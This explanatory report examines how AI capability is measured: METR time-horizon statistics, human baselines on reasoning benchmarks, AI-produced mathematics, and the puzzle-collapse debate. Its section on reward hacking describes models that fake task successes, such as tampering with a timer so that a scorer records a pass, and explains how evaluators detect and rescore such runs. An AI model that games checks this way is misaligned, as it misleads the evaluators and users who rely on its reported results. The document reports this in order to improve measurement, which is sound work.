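METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval therefore reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It does not account for errors in the human times, the shape of the curve or the scoring.

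### Too few long tasks

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, said in a note for METR that the confidence intervals had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. By late 2025 they were wider. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

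Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is also lopsided. The upper bound is more than five times the 12-hour estimate, while the lower bound is a little under half of it. This is because the model fails too few tasks, and only failures can set an upper limit on its horizon. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. When a random redraw of the tasks omits several of those five, the fitted curve hardly falls within the range of the suite, and the 50% point lands far beyond the longest task.

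METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours (interview quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

More long tasks would fix this, but Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take it on.

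Wide intervals also make it hard to rank models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on LessWrong, points to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. The overlap somewhat overstates the problem, because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both horizons together, so the gap between them is less uncertain than the two intervals suggest. Kwa makes this point too, but still sees little reason to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

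### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time a human takes on each task as exact, but most of those times come from a few people, and 29% come from an expert's judgment.

METR's Alexander Barry estimated the error in task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times measured later. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error, and by Barry's figures the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

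Random errors like these don't cancel out at the top of the scale. A six-hour task can be recorded as a 15-hour task, and the tasks with the longest recorded times will include a disproportionate number of such overestimates. A model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to what they would be with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

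More recently, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the horizons and doubling times. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already accounts for so much of the uncertainty.

An error in the same direction on every task would matter more. People work at different speeds, and if METR's testers were all at the slow end of that range, or all at the fast end, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although a failure after eight hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

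ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If stronger testers tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical tester would have needed. Correcting for this would lengthen the times for long tasks but not for short ones. The newest models' horizons would then rise relative to older models', and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

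### Choices in fitting the curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional silly failure there has a large effect on the fit. The fitting procedure penalizes each result by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds a penalty of about 6.9, compared with 0.7 when the predicted rate is 50%. The silly failure therefore flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon of a model near the top of the scale.

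Barry showed how large this effect can be by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although that record is strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Barry then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

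The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Dropping the publicly available tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that cut came from removing RE-Bench, whose five research problems are all public. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these problems, which involves training a small chat model, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program, so Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

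The table shows how several of these choices affect Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The shared-slope figure follows from Barry's noise-adjusted result.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Human times corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
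| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures fall within METR's interval, though the last is barely inside it. The interval extends much further above METR's estimate than below it, but these checks all give lower figures. Seven or eight hours is a better single estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12.

The corrections mostly raise 80% horizons instead of lowering them. Alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, so part of the wide gap between 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the method. At still higher reliability, faulty tasks would affect the estimates more than anything else. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98% of all tasks, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

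### Where longer tasks are no harder

The standard formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. In one of their two models, the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · *f*(log<sub>2</sub>(*t*))

where *a* differs between AI models, *b* is the same for all of them, and *f* is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can rise quickly or slowly but can never fall. METR's standard version makes *f* a straight line and also gives each AI model its own *b*.

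The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. This may be because people spent much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which makes their completion times a poor measure of how hard the work itself was.

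A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look identical on METR's chart. A model with a 15-minute horizon seems almost four times as capable as one with a 4-minute horizon, but its chance of success is only slightly higher at every task length.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight-line version with a shared *b* on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement was concentrated in AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch barely changes recent estimates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

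They also noticed a coincidence in their second model, which estimates each AI's underlying ability separately from its horizon in minutes. When they rescaled these ability estimates to fit on METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

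For longer tasks, they see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue. Cotra suggests it might flatten because longer projects are easier to split up. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, but a month-long software project usually breaks into pieces that several people can work on at once. If AI agents can do the pieces and keep good records, a month-long project might be little harder than a week-long one. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project so cleanly is itself a long task. The line could also steepen, since most months-long projects require people to work together.

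Either bend could mislead anyone looking for a complexity horizon. A slightly better model would appear to improve greatly on a flat stretch. On a steep one, models could improve steadily while their time horizons barely moved, which would look like a fixed limit.

### Reward hacking and rescored runs

Some recorded successes are false. A model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead, and an automatic scorer could record a pass. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and its reviewers then decide whether to rescore them.

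Near the top of the scale, one such decision can change the estimate substantially. In the earlier example of an agent attempting ten 12-hour tasks, eight passes gave a horizon of about 60 hours and seven gave about 32, so reclassifying one pass as a reward hack would cut the estimate almost in half. A loophole may also affect more than one run, because a model that finds it once can find it again on other attempts at the same task.

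Reviewers have to judge whether a clever shortcut is cheating or a legitimate solution, based on what the task's designers intended. The estimated horizon will be too long if they miss hacks and too short if they reject legitimate solutions. The confidence interval does not account for these errors. METR also checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, since a model that runs out may fail a task it could have completed.

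### "Against the METR graph"

The harshest criticism comes from Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication Transformer. Witkin argues that METR's data on how long tasks take humans are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. The sample was small, with 286 successful attempts across the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, or about three per task. METR's staff recruited the testers mainly through their own professional networks, and METR paid them by the hour, so testers earned more if they worked more slowly.

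METR offered bonuses, including one for the fastest successful tester equal to the hourly rate times the average time on the task. For a four-hour task at $50 an hour, that bonus would be $200. Each of four evenly matched testers would earn $50 from it on average, the same as they would earn by taking an extra hour. The bonus therefore gave testers only a weak incentive to hurry, and a weaker one if they expected to lose. Witkin is probably right that the pay scheme lengthened some completion times, though nobody has measured by how much.

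METR had not commented when Transformer published the essay, but its researchers address many of the same points elsewhere. METR agrees that an expert who already knows the project would probably be faster than its human times, and says those times represent a newcomer or freelancer. This makes the figure easier to interpret but doesn't resolve the complaint that a few acquaintances are a poor sample of newcomers.

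Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks before. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. When Barry used only private tasks, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, since memorized answers should have raised most models' scores on the public tasks. But the comparison cannot detect help from training on similar material. A developer could give such help unintentionally because the topics of METR's tasks are public, as *How to game the METR plot* notes. Kwa concedes that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so a gradable test will tend to overstate their models' abilities unless it is more realistic than the tasks they train on.

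Witkin thinks METR's headline should have been that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That result is a poor guide to what models can do now, because the best models in the study had horizons under two hours. The objection that models do worse on messy work still stands, though.

The main dispute is over the growth rate. METR's defenders say that if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend is unaffected. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because an expert can hardly shorten a five-second task but might finish an "eight-hour" one in a fraction of the time. Correcting for that would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, which would slow the measured growth.

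Witkin is right about the direction of the error, but its effect on the long-run trend is modest. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled about 14.4 times, or once every 5.8 months. If experts needed only a fifth of the recorded time for the longest tasks but all of it for the shortest, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 2.4 hours and the doubling time would be 7 months. With an 18-fold error, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own maintainers, the doubling time would be 8.2 months, which is still fast exponential growth.

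Witkin also argues that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, which is true, and that this uncertainty must be enormous. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis suggests that random error in those times adds little uncertainty, but it cannot rule out unrepresentative sampling, which worries Witkin more. Witkin does not accept the similar trends METR found in other fields as independent support. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, Witkin says that the benchmarks behind those trends often rely on guessed human times too, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

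### Level, growth rate and unit

An error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor but does not change the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, an error that large shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the estimated growth rate, especially over short periods. Over the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval give doubling times between 5 and 6.4 months. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, they give anything from about 6 weeks to more than 10 months, even if GPT-5's horizon is exactly right. Kwa reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that consistently misestimating the lengths of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration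 in 2025. The short-run doubling times of three to four months are therefore much less certain than the long-run figure of about six or seven months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also reports that several rival growth curves fit the data about equally well.

Defining the horizon differently can change its growth rate, even with the same data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, and when two curves slope down at similar rates, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. For example, if a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length and people's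 fall by 0.4, raising the model's log-odds by 0.6 at every length adds one doubling to its 50% horizon but three to the crossing point. The faster rate also depends on the testers' failures, many of which had little to do with how hard the task was, so it is weak evidence that models are about to overtake people.

Better statistics would not settle what an hour on METR's scale means. It is an hour for a skilled newcomer on a tidy task that a program can score, and human time may not track difficulty for AI outside that setting. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa still does not know why the relationship fails. Horizons may be much shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts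 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work. The unit is also not fully defined for projects lasting months or years. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's earlier tasks cannot distinguish the two because none of them involves talking to anyone.

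## How do models compare with people on fixed reasoning tests?

On most well-known reasoning tests with a fixed set of questions, the best models now score above the available human results. Those results vary widely in quality. One comes from a panel of 458 people, another comes from eight hurried teams, and one test has no human score.

| Test | Contents | Human reference | Early score | Recent score |
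|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over 100 subjects | No panel of test-takers | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath | Hard math problems with a definite answer | 19% for the average team, 35% for all teams combined | Under 2% (2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | At least two people beat every game | 0.43% (2026) | 100% (November 2026) |
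| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and other work products | A professional's version of the same product | 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | 70.9% wins or ties (December 2025) |

### Expert questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because older tests had become too easy for models. Models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam that many developers used, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to require graduate-level or highly specialized knowledge and have an answer that a quick web search wouldn't find. The first version had 3,000 questions, and the version published in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*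 (2026) has 2,500.

The test's makers tried the questions on leading models and rejected any the models could answer, which is partly why the best early score was only 8%. A new model of the same ability would have scored slightly higher because it would not have made all the same mistakes, but this can't explain much of the later rise. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

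The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, October 2026). The lower figure doesn't indicate a decline, since both the model and the questions differ.

No single person could do well on an exam that runs from medicine to the humanities. A model that scores 74% does far better than any one of the experts who wrote the exam could, but worse than all of them could together, since they supplied the answers. The exam also tests knowledge as much as reasoning. For example, someone who has read the right monograph may need only one step to answer a question about an obscure inscription.

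### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, puts more weight on reasoning. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level. The model can run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer. Nobody grades a proof, so a model can get credit for a correct answer it could not justify.

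Models solved less than 2% of the problems when Epoch launched the test in 2024. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best result at 94% by September 2026. That figure most likely covers Tiers 1 to 3, the base set, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a higher figure, 98%, for Tier 4 in the same month.

In May 2026, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original problems. The version it released in June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12 more, 42% in total. Even a perfect mathematician would have scored well below 100% on the original version. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes an October 2025 estimate by Epoch that less than 70% of the test was within reach of the models of the day. Part of that apparent limit probably came from wrong answers in the key.

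Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the MIT competition that produced the human scores. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and worked on 23 problems for four and a half hours. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, solved five problems, or 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved.

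The hardest problems made up a larger share of the competition than of the full test. When Epoch reweighted the results to match the full test, the human score rose to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. Epoch's analyst thinks the most informative baseline is between 30% and 50%, but doubts the adjustment because the same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full test.

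A score of 94% is far above the human baseline, but the human teams had only about 12 minutes per problem, and a typical problem on the test takes a specialist hours. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, and the teams worked from the uncorrected version of the test. The result shows that models beat talented people working under a tight time limit. Nobody has measured how a specialist would do with a week to work.

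### Novel puzzles

AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each puzzle in the final set. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

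The third version consists of turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goal. They have to work out what counts as winning by trying actions and seeing what happens.

ARC-AGI-3 has the best human data of the four tests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions with 458 members of the public at a test center in San Francisco. Around ten people tried a typical game, once each. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each one, but most individual attempts failed. On the 25 games with public data, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

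The score depends on both success and efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions used by people who completed it, and a model that matches this number on every level scores 100%. The median excludes people who gave up, so models are compared with a typical successful player, who is better than the typical participant.

Models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September 2026. At its maximum effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

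These scores depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup in July because the software discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarize older material instead of losing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

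A person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so OpenAI's setup is closer to the conditions of the human panel. ARC Prize prefers a common setup so it can compare companies' models on equal terms, and it now reports results from both setups. The gap is still large. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

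A model that needs few actions can still cost more than a person. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or at least $170 a game, since the hidden set has at most 110 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Professional deliverables

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, uses work products such as spreadsheets and slide presentations instead of puzzles. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and are drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *GDPval*). An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled results, one from a model and one from a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie, according to Epoch AI.

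In the first *GDPVAL* results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025). GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and much stronger models have come out since.

When ties count toward the score, a model that equals the professionals would score above 50%, the threshold people often use for parity. If two equally good workers tied a fifth of the time, each would win 40% of comparisons and win or tie 60%. GPT-5.2's score is also above 60%, but it does not measure how bad the losses were. A model could win seven times in ten by a small margin and make a serious mistake in one of the other three.

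Appearance may also strongly affect graders' choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text. Claude was especially good at layout, whereas GPT-5 was more accurate and better at calculations. But slide and plain-text tasks may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that good formatting misled the graders.

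### Why "above the human baseline" can mislead

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) reviews more than 100 human baselines for AI tests and finds that they are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. The tests above have several of the weaknesses common among these baselines.

The human samples on these tests are small. Two people set the reference for ARC-AGI-1, which is too few to estimate how well people do on average. Even the much larger ARC-AGI-3 study has few people per game. In one game, two of 14 players won, so the share of the public who could win might be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

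People may also have had little reason to try hard. ARC-AGI-3 players received about $130 for taking part and another $5 for each game they won, so one more win raised their pay by about 4%. The best FrontierMath team won $1,000, or $200 to $250 each. Experts might work quite differently on a problem of their own that they care about.

Models and people often don't have equal tools in these tests. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human players could not use code or a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result from this setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

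We can learn about people from exam results because we know roughly what else a person who passes can do. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns against assuming that an exam designed for humans is a useful test of a fluent language model. It recommends control experiments, which could rule out other explanations for a good score, the most common being that the model is good at the test and not much else.

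### Are models only good at the tests?

ARC-AGI provides some of the best evidence that models' scores partly reflect familiarity with the tests. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a model correctly named the colors in its puzzles, although the prompt gave only numbers and never said which color each stood for. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training. Skill at one version also transfers poorly to the next. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Lost reasoning accounts for some of that gap, but smaller models still show it. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

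A system can also score well on ARC-AGI without being very capable in general. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the 24% that won the 2025 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 from an open-source model more than 2,000 times that size, run on modest hardware. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, the agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, a sensible way to learn anything, but one that a person had chosen for them.

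To guard against memorized answers, testers usually give models questions they cannot have seen. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on puzzles it has kept from the public. FrontierMath allows a stricter check, because OpenAI paid for the test and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that, in an earlier edition of the tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch removed seven problems when it corrected the tier, leaving 41, so at least 13 of the 20 should remain. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. If that score covers the whole private set, the model solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never had, which memorized answers can't explain.

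Keeping a test's questions hidden is less effective at ruling out practice on similar ones. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months of its launch, while developers had 25 public games to practice on and users submitted nearly a million scorecards. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress" toward generalization but does not claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. The first scores on that version will be better evidence of general ability than another point gained on ARC-AGI-3.

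### Problems nobody had solved

In May 2026, Epoch's Greg Burnham wrote that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than AI. Tests built from open research problems lack the last one because nobody has solved the problems yet, so there is no human score to compare models with, and models can't have memorized the answers.

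A math problem can be open because generations of experts failed to solve it or because hardly anyone tried. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many of which turned out to need only modest effort. For a harder test, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them, to pick 68 that were both difficult and significant. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

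With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. It solved one on all six attempts and another on all four, but all 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems failed. METR found a similar pattern on software tasks near a model's time horizon, where failures clustered on particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

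These results understate the models' mathematical ability because the proofs had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a stronger, unreleased model. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew the three the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems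 by October 29, with many of the solutions in this release.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made partial progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, so its rate of complete solutions is lower. No mathematician has ever attempted 4,000 open problems across so many fields. But someone who gave the model one particular problem should have expected it to fail. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's major results in mathematics an "existence proof". They show that AI can do such work, but not how often it succeeds.

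The deepest result came later that month, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. For example, a thin spherical shell of sound with radius 1, thickness δ and height 1 has its energy spread through a volume of roughly δ. When the shell moves inward and reaches the center, that energy is squeezed into a ball of volume roughly δ³. Energy is proportional to volume times height squared, so the wave's height must grow to about 1/δ. A shell one-hundredth as thick as its radius becomes about 100 times as tall, but only for about one-hundredth of the time it took to reach the center.

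A wave can therefore be extremely sharp at one instant but much less sharp on average over time. Mathematicians measure this by averaging the wave's height raised to some power *p* and taking the *p*th root. Since the shell's peak lasts for only a fraction δ of the time, averaging over time multiplies its contribution by δ<sup>1/*p*</sup>. The conjecture is roughly that every wave improves by almost that much when *p* is large enough.

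The result is difficult to prove because it must hold in every case. High-frequency waves travel in narrow beams, and perhaps someone could aim many beams so that they kept crossing and stayed tall for a long time. Ruling this out requires showing that thin tubes pointing in different directions cannot overlap too much. That is why the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The new proof covers every dimension and also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about how waves concentrate.

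OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) gives a proof for a problem that specialists had worked on for 35 years. The models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. If there is a fixed ceiling on mathematical reasoning, it must therefore be above the difficulty of this problem.

People and models have also produced results together. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Epoch found that 25% of new math preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. It will soon be hard to find a human baseline in mathematics that doesn't include a model's help.

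## Does reasoning collapse beyond a certain complexity?

As researchers make a puzzle larger, reasoning models go from almost always solving it to almost always failing. This is the best experimental evidence for a fixed ceiling, but it is weaker than it first appears. A small chance of error at each step can produce the same drop, and newer models have often solved larger puzzles before failing.

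### Apple's puzzles

The debate began in June 2025 with Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which questioned whether math contests were a reliable test of reasoning. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American math competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better, so the 2024 questions may have leaked into training data. The paper instead used four puzzles that can be made any size and that a program can check move by move.

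The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In Checker Jumping, two groups of *n* checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player must find the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks.

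The main comparison was between models with and without a chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on and off. On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the models with one were more accurate. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though the models with a chain of thought reached zero at a larger puzzle size.

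Two other findings suggested that the collapse was more than ordinary difficulty with harder puzzles. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the point of collapse, even though most runs were far below the 64,000-token limit. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt. This should have helped if finding the method was the hard part, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The paper suggests that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

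### Was the test at fault?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared the same month. According to *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen meant it as satire, with Anthropic's Claude as the main author, but it went viral and contained real objections.

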